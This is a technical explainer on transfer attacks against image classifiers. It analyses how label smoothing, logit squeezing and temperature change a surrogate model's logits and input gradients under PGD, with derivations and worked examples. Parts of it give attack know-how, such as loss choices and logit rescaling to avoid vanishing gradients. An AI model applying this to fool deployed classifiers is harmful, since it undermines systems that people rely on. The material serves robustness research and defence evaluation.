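# Label smoothing, logit squeezing and output calibration of surrogate models in transfer attacks

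## Transfer attacks and the surrogate outputs they depend on

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that has been altered so that a classifier mislabels it, often too slightly for a person to notice. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can compute one fairly easily, because the weights can be used to calculate how each pixel affects the output. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a surrogate model they control and applying it to the target model, whose gradients they can't access. This can work because models that learn the same task often fail on the same perturbed inputs.

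How often a transfer attack works depends heavily on the surrogate model. Several common training techniques, especially label smoothing, make a classifier's outputs less extreme. Developers mostly adopt these techniques for reasons unrelated to attacks, but they also change the gradient that an attacker uses to compute a perturbation.

### From the image to the target model

Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a cat that both models classify correctly, and wants the target model to label it as anything else. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches in small steps on the surrogate. The attacker first sets a budget ε, the most any pixel may change. A common value is 8/255, which is eight levels on the 0–255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

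The search begins at a random point within the budget. At each step the attacker runs the current image through the surrogate, computes a loss that grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse, and differentiates that loss with respect to the pixels. The result is the input gradient. For each pixel it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. PGD keeps only the sign of each number, moves every pixel by a fixed step η in the direction of its sign, and then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the step as

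x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) ),

where L is the loss and Π is the pulling back, or projection. One of their standard settings is 20 steps of ε/10 each. That adds up to 2ε, just enough for a pixel that keeps moving the same way to reach its limit from any random starting point.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards its size, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.5 changes by the same amount as one with a derivative of 0.0005.

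After the last step, the attacker gives the perturbed photograph to the target model. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) defines a strict version of the black-box setting, in which the attacker doesn't know the target model's architecture or parameters and cannot query it. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model under attack. A transfer attacker has white-box access to the surrogate but only black-box access to the target model.

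The attack on the cat photograph is untargeted, because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the label in advance, say "fox", and takes steps that lower the loss for "fox" instead of raising the loss for "cat". *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) defines an untargeted attack as successful when the target model's output differs from the true label y, and a targeted attack as successful when the output equals the chosen label y_t.

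The second condition is much harder to meet. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With an ordinary surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the untargeted attack fooled a ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier) 79.9% of the time, and the targeted attack 39.4%. On ImageNet, which usually has 1,000 classes, Kannan and colleagues report only targeted results. They follow other researchers' argument that an untargeted attack there can succeed by swapping one dog breed for a very similar one, which means little.

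The transfer success rate is the share of perturbed inputs that fool the target model, but papers measure it differently. Zhang and colleagues count a success when the surrogate and target models both classify the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly. Others report the target model's accuracy on the perturbed inputs, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

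The loss in a PGD step comes from the surrogate's outputs. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a three-class surrogate gives the cat photograph the logits 4, 2 and 1:

| Class | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 | Ordinary label | Smoothed label (α = 0.1) |
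|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.844 | 0.629 | 1 | 0.933 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.114 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.033 |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for both training and attack, multiplies each class's label value by the negative logarithm of its probability and sums the results. With the ordinary label, only the cat term is nonzero, so the loss is −ln 0.844, about 0.17. If a perturbation moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.35, the loss rises to about 1.05, and the surrogate's prediction changes to "dog".

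The outputs also affect the gradient. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, give the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit as the probability minus the label. For the original photograph, this is −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the sum of the three logits' pixel derivatives, weighted by these numbers. The perturbation therefore depends on how each logit responds to the pixels and on how the surrogate spreads its probability over the classes, and a regularizer can change either.

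Attackers normally compute this loss with the ordinary label, even on a surrogate that learned from smoothed ones.

### Four ways to soften or describe the outputs

Label smoothing changes the training labels so that the true class gets 1 − α + α/K instead of 1 and every other class gets α/K instead of 0, where K is the number of classes. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it with an improved version of Inception, a family of image classifiers from Google. They argued that ordinary labels keep training pushing the true class's logit further above the rest, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1. They expected this to cause overfitting and to make the model less able to adapt. Smoothed labels give every class a nonzero target, so the loss rises when the true class's logit gets too far above the others. This keeps the logit gap (the true class's logit minus another's) moderate.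 On ImageNet with α = 0.1, label smoothing consistently lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, a small gain that took almost no extra computation.

Notation varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues assign probability 1 − p to the true class and split p among the other classes, so with ten classes their p = 0.1 corresponds to an α of about 0.11.

Logit squeezing adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the training loss. It was introduced as a defence, whereas label smoothing was first used to improve accuracy. Kannan and colleagues were testing a defence that encourages a model to give similar logits to an image and its perturbed copy, and as a control they paired random clean images instead. Unexpectedly, the control also produced high accuracy under attack on two datasets of digit images. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small and so discouraging overconfidence.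 They then penalized the logits' norm without any pairing, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST this worked better than pairing clean images.

Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before the softmax. In the table, T = 2 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.844 to 0.629. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted label doesn't either. Unlike smoothing and squeezing, a temperature set after training doesn't change the weights, so an attacker can adjust it on any surrogate without retraining.

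People usually change the temperature to improve calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration got worse in modern networks even as their classification error fell, and that temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and often the most effective. The usual procedure, described in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), is to choose the single T that minimizes cross-entropy on a labelled dataset.

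Label smoothing has a similar effect during training. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compares it with temperature scaling by expected calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes), the error was 0.150 with ordinary labels. A temperature of 1.9 reduced it to 0.021, and smoothing with α = 0.05 reduced it to 0.024. Smoothing also changes the network in ways that rescaling a finished model's logits cannot. Müller and colleagues found that it packs the training images of each class into tight clusters and erases much of the information about which other classes an image resembles.

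### Smoothing in weights that anyone can download

Attackers who need a surrogate often download one. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page describes two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, both available through TorchVision, PyTorch's image library. The older set, V1, comes from a simple training recipe and reaches 76.13% accuracy. The newer set, V2, reaches 80.858% and is the "DEFAULT" option.

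The documentation page mentions only a "new training recipe" for V2. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) gives the recipe, which includes label smoothing at 0.1, the value from the Inception paper. The TorchVision developers credit smoothing with 0.318 percentage points of the improvement. They used the same recipe for ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and a ResNeXt-50. The EfficientNetV2 training command in Debian's copy of TorchVision's instructions also sets label smoothing to 0.1.

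So an attacker who uses the default ResNet-50 gets a surrogate trained with label smoothing, even if they didn't choose it for that reason. But the V2 recipe also uses mixup and cutmix, which blend pairs of training images and their labels, and it trains for 600 epochs instead of 90. If V1 and V2 differ as surrogates, label smoothing is only one of the possible causes.

### Robust-looking models and poor surrogates

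Researchers first noticed the effect of smoothing on gradients while testing defences. Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with very heavy label smoothing (α = 0.9). Under white-box PGD, it still classified about 75% of images correctly, while the same architecture without smoothing fell to 0%. But when they computed PGD perturbations on an ordinarily trained model and applied them to the smoothed one, its accuracy dropped to 8.15%. The smoothed model therefore had adversarial examples that PGD had failed to find using that model's own gradients. Apparent robustness that results from gradients that are poor guides for the attack is called gradient masking.

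In that experiment, the defender held the smoothed model, and the danger was a false sense of security. An attacker may instead use a smoothed model as a surrogate against somebody else's classifier, in which case a misleading gradient keeps the attacker from finding a successful perturbation. The experiment showed that perturbations from an ordinary surrogate can easily fool a smoothed target, but it does not establish how well perturbations from a smoothed surrogate transfer to an ordinary target.

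Zhang and colleagues call a model smooth when its curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, is small. The gradient of such a model changes little between nearby inputs, and their theoretical analysis suggests that attacks from smoother surrogates might transfer better. Label smoothing lowered the curvature on both of their datasets, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but attacks from the smoothed surrogates always transferred worse than attacks from ordinary ones. Against the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for example, the success rate of untargeted attacks fell from 79.9% to 47.5% at the mildest smoothing they tried.

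Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images, also produces models that resist white-box attack and have low curvature, yet it can improve a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped when the training perturbations were small and hurt when they were large. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which tests surrogates on 2,000 ImageNet images, warns that widespread adversarial training could supply attackers with especially powerful surrogates.

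A surrogate's white-box robustness alone seems to be a poor guide to how well attacks transfer from it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong white-box attack and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a strong one looks unlikely.

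A smaller surrogate gradient would not be enough to explain label smoothing's effect on transfer, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. Dividing every component by a hundred would produce the same perturbation, as long as the values didn't become too small for the computer to represent.

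## How label smoothing and logit squeezing limit the logits

Label smoothing keeps the logit gap moderate because the smoothed loss is lowest at one particular finite gap. The smoothing strength α and the number of classes K determine the size of that gap. Logit squeezing also has a finite optimum, but it acts on the logits instead of the gaps between them.

### The smoothed loss in terms of logit gaps

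Write t for the true class, z_i for the logit of class i, p_i for its softmax probability, and M_i = z_t − z_i for the logit gap between the true class and a wrong class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e^{z_t} turns the ordinary cross-entropy into

−ln p_t = ln(1 + Σ e^{−M_i}),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The ratio of p_t to p_i is e^{M_i}, so a wrong class has −ln p_i = −ln p_t + M_i.

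The smoothed loss gives −ln p_t the weight 1 − α + α/K and gives each −ln p_i the weight α/K. After substituting the expression for −ln p_i, every term contains −ln p_t, and the weights add up to 1. What remains is the form that Fu and colleagues use:

smoothed loss = ln(1 + Σ e^{−M_i}) + (α/K) Σ M_i.

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of α/K for every unit of logit gap. The cat photograph from the previous section had logits of 4, 2 and 1, so its gaps are 2 and 3. With α = 0.1, the penalty is (0.1/3) × 5, or about 0.17, which roughly doubles the ordinary loss of 0.17.

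*MaxSup* (2025) writes the same extra term as α times the difference between the true class's logit and the average logit. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) starts instead from the divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's output. Up to a constant, this divergence behaves like a linear penalty on each logit's distance from the largest one. The penalty is smallest when all the logits are equal.

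### The optimal gap

To find the minimum, differentiate the smoothed loss with respect to the gap M_u of one wrong class u:

α/K − e^{−M_u} / (1 + Σ e^{−M_i}).

The fraction is just p_u, the probability that the model gives to class u. The derivative is therefore zero when p_u = α/K. If this holds for every wrong class, the true class has the remaining probability, 1 − α + α/K, and the model's output matches the smoothed label exactly. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

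optimal gap = ln( (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K) ).

The loss is convex in the logits, so this is its minimum. For the cat photograph, the formula gives a gap of ln 28, or about 3.3. The model currently assigns 0.114 to "dog" and 0.042 to "fox", both above the target of 0.033, so a training step on this image would widen both gaps. If both gaps were 5, each wrong class would have a probability of about 0.007, which is below the target, and the step would narrow them.

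With ten classes, the optimal gap is about 4.5 at α = 0.1, 2.4 at α = 0.5 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, it is about 9.1, because more classes share the same α. At this usual setting of 0.1, each wrong class has a target of 0.0001 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, so an ImageNet model has gaps about twice as large as those of a CIFAR-10 model.

### Why ordinary labels set no finite limit

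Without label smoothing (α = 0), the derivative is −p_u. A softmax probability is never exactly zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. With ten classes and equal gaps, the unsmoothed loss is about 0.06 at a gap of 5, 0.0004 at a gap of 10, and practically zero at a gap of 20. With α = 0.1, the smoothed loss at a gap of 20 is 1.8, compared with a minimum of 0.50.

In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) prove that at least one of the optimal logits is infinite with ordinary labels and no logit squeezing, but that all of them can be finite with label smoothing or logit squeezing. The proofs assume that the network can give each training image any logits, which is only approximately true of real networks.

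Ordinary training still ends with finite logits, because the derivative shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, so the gap is growing very slowly by the time training stops. Kanai and colleagues also say that weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and early stopping kept the layers of their unregularized network from amplifying their inputs enormously.

They also tried capping the logits directly by passing the network's final scores through tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. This limits the logits, but the scores that go into tanh still have no finite optimum, because the training loss keeps falling as they grow in magnitude.

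In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) study a simpler model, a linear classifier with two classes and a single logit. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, ordinary training drives the length of the weight vector towards infinity. A convex penalty on the logit, such as label smoothing, gives each sample's loss a minimum at a finite logit value, and the logits cluster around that value. They generally can't all reach it, because all samples share one weight vector. The clusters were looser on test data than on training data.

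Beck and colleagues also separated the weight vector's length from its direction. In a simulation with a squared-logit penalty, the direction changed abruptly as soon as the penalty was introduced, then stayed fairly stable as the penalty grew stronger, while the length kept changing. In a linear classifier the weight vector is also the logit's input gradient, so even in this simple case the regularizer changes the gradient's direction as well as its length.

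### Measured logits

Fu and colleagues report approximate logit ranges for CIFAR-10 models at ten smoothing strengths. The table lists six of these ranges next to the optimal gap from the formula.

| α | Optimal gap | Measured logit range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
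| 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

At all nine nonzero strengths, the measured width is 3% to 12% larger than the optimal gap. This is surprisingly good agreement for a formula that uses only one fact about the network, its number of classes. Some excess is expected, since the width is measured from the lowest logit to the highest, while the formula describes a single image at its optimum.

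Even mild smoothing changes the logits greatly. Going from no smoothing to α = 0.1 cuts the width from 20 to about 5, while increasing α further to 0.9 removes only about 4 more.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, made a similar measurement with an 18-layer ResNet. On unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary model's logits covered a range of about 20, while a heavily smoothed model's covered about 1.2. The smoothed model's logits also fell into two much more distinct groups, as the formula suggests, because at the optimum the true class has one value and all the wrong classes share another.

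### Two conventions for the smoothing strength

Summers and Dinneen set their smoothing strength to 0.75, but that number is not an α. Like Zhang and colleagues, they give the true class 1 − p and split p equally among the K − 1 wrong classes. (This p, without a subscript, is a smoothing strength and not a softmax probability.) In the α convention, the true class also receives a share of the probability that smoothing spreads out, so its label falls by less. Matching the labels gives

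p = α(K − 1)/K.

The optimal gap in terms of p is ln((1 − p)(K − 1)/p). For Summers and Dinneen's p of 0.75, this is ln 3, or about 1.1, close to the measured 1.2. If their 0.75 were treated as α instead, the predicted gap would be about 1.5.

Szegedy et al. and Fu et al. use the α convention. Kanai et al. also write α, but they divide it among the wrong classes only, so their α is p in this notation.

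The choice between α and p hardly matters on ImageNet, where α = 0.1 corresponds to p = 0.0999, but it matters a great deal on CIFAR-10 at high smoothing strengths. The α = 0.9 CIFAR-10 model of Fu and colleagues corresponds to p = 0.81 and still has a target gap of 0.75. At p = 0.9, every class has a label of 0.1, so the labels no longer indicate the image's true class.

### The logits under a squeezing penalty

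Suppose a squeezed model trains on ordinary labels with the penalty λ‖z‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared logits. The derivative of the total loss with respect to one logit is then p_k − y_k + 2λz_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p_k is the softmax probability. Setting it to zero gives

z_k = (y_k − p_k)/(2λ).

Since y_k − p_k lies between −1 and 1, no optimal logit exceeds 1/(2λ) in absolute value. The true class's logit is positive and the others are negative. The logits sum to zero because the labels and the probabilities both sum to 1.

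The equation has the probabilities on its right-hand side, and these depend on the logits, so it needs a numerical solution. Take ten classes and λ = 0.05. By symmetry, the nine wrong classes have equal logits, and the equation reduces to one unknown, the gap M:

M = 100/(e^M + 9).

The right-hand side is 3.4 at M = 3, which is too high, and 3.0 at M = 3.2, which is too low, so the solution is about 3.1. The true class then has a logit of 2.8 and a probability of 0.72, and each wrong class has a logit of −0.31. Label smoothing would need an α of about 0.31 to produce the same gap between them.

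Papers don't agree on the norm, however. Kannan and colleagues write only that they penalize "the norm of the logits" and give no formula for it. Kanai and colleagues define the penalty as (λ/2)‖z‖², so their λ = 0.1 equals 0.05 in the calculation above. (The square is missing where they state their result, but the derivative they use belongs to the squared version.)

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi et al., 2019) uses a penalty of β times the unsquared Frobenius norm of the logits in a mini-batch, which is the square root of the sum of all their squares. A squared penalty pulls harder on larger logits, while the total pull of the unsquared norm stays at β whatever their size. The unsquared norm also links the images in a batch, because the pull on one image's logits depends on how large the others' are. It can even make all-zero logits optimal, which happens for a single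 image with ten classes when β is above about 0.95, whereas the squared penalty always leaves some gap between the logits.

A squeezing strength is hard to interpret without its formula. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach et al., 2018) used strengths of 0.5 on MNIST, 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet. If these multiply the squared norm, the optimal logit gaps are about 0.9 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing would need an α of about 0.88 and 0.75, respectively, to produce similar gaps, while developers typically use 0.1 to improve accuracy.

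Real squeezed models may not follow the formula this closely. Researchers often train them on images with added random noise, and Shafahi and colleagues found that squeezing with this noise widened the logit gap. The widening grew with the strength of the penalty and disappeared without the noise. For a network that can fit each image freely, the formula implies that a stronger penalty narrows the gap, so it is probably a poor guide to models trained with noise.

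### Differences between logits and their absolute size

Adding 100 to every logit doesn't change the gaps between them or the probabilities, so the smoothed loss stays the same. Kannan and colleagues point out that label smoothing allows very large logits as long as the resulting probabilities are smooth. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a logit of 104.5 for the true class and 100 for the others gives the same loss as 4.5 and 0. Logit squeezing with λ = 0.05 penalizes the first set by about 5,000 and the second by about 1.

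Label smoothing determines the differences between logits, while logit squeezing limits their absolute size. Squeezing also narrows the differences, because logits that are all close to zero are close to each other.

In practice, smoothed models don't seem to drift towards large logits. The ranges that Fu and colleagues measured are roughly what they would be if each image's logits summed to zero. At α = 0.9, for example, the true class would then be at 0.67 and the others at −0.07, and the measured range is −0.08 to 0.7. A likely reason is that the derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits always sum to zero. Plain gradient steps on the last layer therefore raise some logits and lower others without shifting their average, and weight decay shrinks any offset left from the random starting weights. Smoothed and squeezed networks can end up with similar logits, even though only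 squeezing penalizes their size.

Adversarial logit pairing, the main defence that Kannan and colleagues proposed, also shrinks the logits as a side effect, because shrinking them all is one way to bring those of an image and its perturbed copy closer together. In an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, adding pairing to adversarial training reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02.

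### The confidence penalty

The confidence penalty, a method closely related to label smoothing, acts on the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Szegedy and colleagues mentioned the idea in 2015 but did not test it. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) subtract β times the entropy from the ordinary loss, so that overconfident outputs have a higher loss. They relate the two methods through the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. Label smoothing penalizes the divergence of the uniform distribution from the model's output, while the confidence penalty penalizes the divergence of the model's output from the uniform distribution.

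The direction of the KL divergence matters most for very confident outputs. Label smoothing's penalty grows without limit as the logit gap widens, whereas the entropy term in the confidence penalty changes the loss by at most β ln K. The confidence penalty still has a finite optimum, because the cross-entropy loss levels off even faster than the entropy term. If the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by the same gap M, setting the derivative to zero gives M × p_t = 1/β, where p_t is the true class's probability.

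On CIFAR-10, Pereyra and colleagues tested label smoothing and the confidence penalty, and each method gave its best results at a strength of 0.1. The optimal logit gap at that strength is 4.5 for label smoothing (α = 0.1) and about 10 for the confidence penalty (β = 0.1).

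## What limited logits do to the input gradient

PGD takes only the input gradient from the surrogate, so limits on the logits can affect a transfer attack only by changing that gradient. In matrix form, the chain-rule sum from the cat example is

input gradient = Jᵀr, where r = p − y.

J is the logit Jacobian. Its row for class i, written ∇z_i, holds the derivative of that class's logit with respect to every pixel. The vector r is the softmax residual p − y, where p is the surrogate's probabilities and y is the label the attacker uses in the loss.

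The residual depends only on the logits, so the optimal gaps are enough to calculate it. Measuring trained networks is the only way to find out how the Jacobian changes, because the Jacobian depends on how training shaped the whole network.

### The residual on a clean image

Suppose a ten-class surrogate has the same logit gap to every wrong class. The table gives its residual on an unperturbed image when the attacker uses the ordinary label. The values are calculated, not measured, and the smoothed and squeezed rows assume the network has reached its optimum.

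| Surrogate | Logit gap | Residual of the true class | Residual of each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, α = 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.81 | 0.09 |
| Squeezed, λ = 0.05 (squared norm) | 3.1 | −0.28 | 0.031 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 4.5 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | 10 | −0.00041 | 0.000045 |
| Ordinary | 15 | −0.0000028 | 0.00000031 |
| Ordinary | 17 | −0.00000037 | 0.00000004 |

With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the true class's residual is more than 30,000 times as large as in an unsmoothed model with a logit gap of 15. Such a gap is realistic, since Fu and colleagues measured a logit range of about 20 in an unsmoothed CIFAR-10 model.

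With gaps this wide, rounding becomes a problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 0.00000012 higher, and adding less than half of that to 1 leaves it unchanged. The softmax adds a term e^{−M} for each wrong class to the true class's 1. Once the gap passes 16.6, each term is too small to register, so if the software adds them one at a time, p_t comes out as exactly 1 and the true class's residual as exactly 0. (If it adds the nine small terms together first, this happens at a gap of about 18.8.)

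The wrong classes' residuals stay nonzero at much larger logit gaps, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent very small numbers when they aren't added to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that e^{−M} itself becomes zero at a gap of about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic and 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic. At gaps between the point where the true class's residual becomes zero and the point where the wrong classes' residuals do, the gradient still raises the wrong classes' logits but has lost the term that lowers the true class's.

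Input gradients do vanish in practice. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a defended CIFAR-10 model whose input gradient was zero at almost every pixel. PGD worked far better once they divided the logits by a constant. Yu and colleagues tested the same defence. The model's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.12% when they rescaled the logits at every step. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, also reports zero gradients at the softmax layer during PGD and attributes them to 32-bit arithmetic in PyTorch.

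Rescaling the logits lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points on the other fourteen CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested with the same kind of perturbation. Even these drops may not come entirely from better precision, because rescaling also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes.

Label smoothing and logit squeezing both keep the logit gaps small, which prevents the residual from vanishing. So if a smoothed surrogate produces weak transfer attacks, a vanishing residual is unlikely to be the cause, at least when the attacker uses the ordinary label.

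### An attack that uses the smoothed label

An attacker who reuses the surrogate's training loss computes the gradient with the smoothed label instead. At the optimum, the predicted probabilities equal that label, so the residual is zero for every class and the input gradient vanishes, whatever the Jacobian is.

PGD's random start moves the image away from this point, but the gradient direction can still be wrong. With ten classes and α = 0.1, an image with a logit gap of 5 is slightly past the optimum of 4.5. Its residual is +0.033 for the true class and −0.0036 for each wrong class, the opposite of the signs in the table. A step that increases the loss would raise the true class's logit relative to the others and make the surrogate more confident in the correct class.

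The same thing happens with logit squeezing if the attacker includes the penalty in the attack's loss, because the gradients of the penalty and the cross-entropy cancel at the optimum. The attacker can avoid both problems by using the ordinary label and no penalty, and the rest of this section assumes that loss.

### Why a smaller gradient usually makes no difference

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so scaling the whole gradient up or down doesn't change the steps. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz et al., 2022) makes the same point.

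This also applies to the Jacobian. If label smoothing merely divided all of a network's logits by four, every pixel derivative would shrink by a factor of four too. Shafahi and colleagues give a useful way to check what that would do to robustness. If the logits respond linearly to the pixels, the smallest per-pixel change that makes wrong class i overtake the true class is

(z_t − z_i) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_i‖₁,

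where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two classes' pixel derivatives. Dividing the logits by four shrinks the top and the bottom equally, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, this formula predicted that 54.97% of images would withstand a budget of 8/255, and the measured figure was 56.22%.

The first exception is underflow. *sign*(0) is 0, so a pixel whose derivative rounds to zero doesn't move. Confident outputs can cause this, and so can averaging the loss over a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. PyTorch and TensorFlow average by default. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares this default with a summed loss, and repeats both in 16-bit precision to see whether vanishing gradients explain why the attacks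 get weaker.

The gradient's size also matters if the attacker adds the raw gradient times a fixed step size, without taking its sign. Dividing the gradient by a hundred then makes each step a hundred times shorter.

Many transfer attacks use momentum, which means they add each new gradient to a running total and take the sign of the total. If they add raw gradients, a large gradient early in the attack can outweigh many small ones later, so changes in gradient size affect the attack's direction. MI-FGSM, the standard momentum attack, avoids this by dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it. An attack that sums the losses of several surrogates has a similar problem, because the surrogate with the largest gradient dominates the sum. On a clean image, that surrogate would probably be one trained with label smoothing.

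Some attacks have no fixed budget for the perturbation δ and instead minimize ‖δ‖ + c·l(x + δ), where l is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success and c is a constant. If l is made of logit differences, dividing the logits by four also divides l by four, so the same c puts less weight on fooling the surrogate and more on keeping the perturbation small. The attacker can correct this by choosing a larger c.

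Only the first of these exceptions affects PGD with a sign step, a fixed budget and a single surrogate, and smoothing makes that exception less likely.

### How smoothing changes the direction of an untargeted attack

The residual also determines how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. Its entries add up to zero, so the true class's entry equals minus the sum of the others, and the input gradient becomes

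Σ p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_t).

The sum runs over the wrong classes. The difference in brackets is the pull towards class i, the direction that raises that class's logit relative to the true class's. Yu and colleagues use the same form, with each wrong class's probability as its weight. The weights add up to 1 − p_t, and this total only rescales the gradient, so only their relative sizes affect PGD.

In an ordinary model, the relative weights can be very unequal. The ratio between two classes' weights is *e* raised to the difference between their gaps, so a difference of 4.6 gives weights of 99% and 1%. In a smoothed model at its optimum, every wrong class has the same gap and therefore the same weight, for any α above zero.

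Equal weights can change the signs of a step. Take an image of a cat with only two pixels, and suppose that the pull towards "dog" is (1, 0.2) and the pull towards "fox" is (−1.5, 0.4). An ordinary surrogate with a gap of 10 to "dog" and 14.6 to "fox" combines them as

0.99 × (1, 0.2) + 0.01 × (−1.5, 0.4) = (0.975, 0.202),

so the attacker brightens both pixels. If a smoothed surrogate had the same pulls, it would combine them as

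0.5 × (1, 0.2) + 0.5 × (−1.5, 0.4) = (−0.25, 0.30),

and the attacker would darken the first pixel and brighten the second. The table shows what a step of size η does to each class's logit relative to that of "cat".

| Surrogate | Signs of the step | Dog relative to cat | Fox relative to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (+, +) | +1.2η | −1.1η |
| Smoothed | (−, +) | −0.8η | +1.9η |

The two surrogates have identical Jacobians but send the image towards different classes. Which step transfers better depends on the target model. Suppose the target has the same pulls and the budget allows a single step of size 2. With the ordinary surrogate's step, "dog" gains 2.4 on "cat", and with the smoothed surrogate's step, "fox" gains 3.8. If the target's gaps are 2 for "dog" and 6 for "fox", only the ordinary surrogate's step fools it. If both gaps are 3, only the smoothed surrogate's step does.

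After the first step the gaps are no longer equal, and the smoothed surrogate starts to give more weight to the class that is ahead, though more slowly than an ordinary surrogate does. If two wrong classes' gaps differ by 1 on the smoothed surrogate, the leading class gets 73% of their combined weight. If the ordinary surrogate's logits are four times as spread out, the difference becomes 4 and the leading class gets 98%.

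### Equal weights as a deliberate choice

Attackers sometimes weight the wrong classes equally on purpose. Zhang, Benz and colleagues wanted an attack to push the true class as far down the target model's ranking as possible, not just out of first place. They argued that cross-entropy and the margin loss (the highest wrong logit minus the true class's) prioritize fooling the network quickly. Their alternative, relative cross-entropy, subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes from the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Its derivative with respect to the logits is 1/K − y, which gives every wrong class the same weight.

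They illustrate the difference with three classes whose logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, the first being the true class. Cross-entropy gives the wrong class with the higher logit about 81% of the weight on the two wrong classes, the margin loss gives it 100%, and relative cross-entropy gives it 50%.

A smoothed surrogate at its optimum has probabilities (1 − α)y + α/K. Subtracting the ordinary label y leaves α(1/K − y), which is α times the derivative of relative cross-entropy with respect to the logits. So, on a clean training image that the smoothed surrogate fits perfectly, PGD takes the same first step with ordinary cross-entropy as with relative cross-entropy. This algebraic equivalence weakens as the attack moves the image away from the optimum, because relative cross-entropy keeps the weights on the incorrect classes equal throughout.

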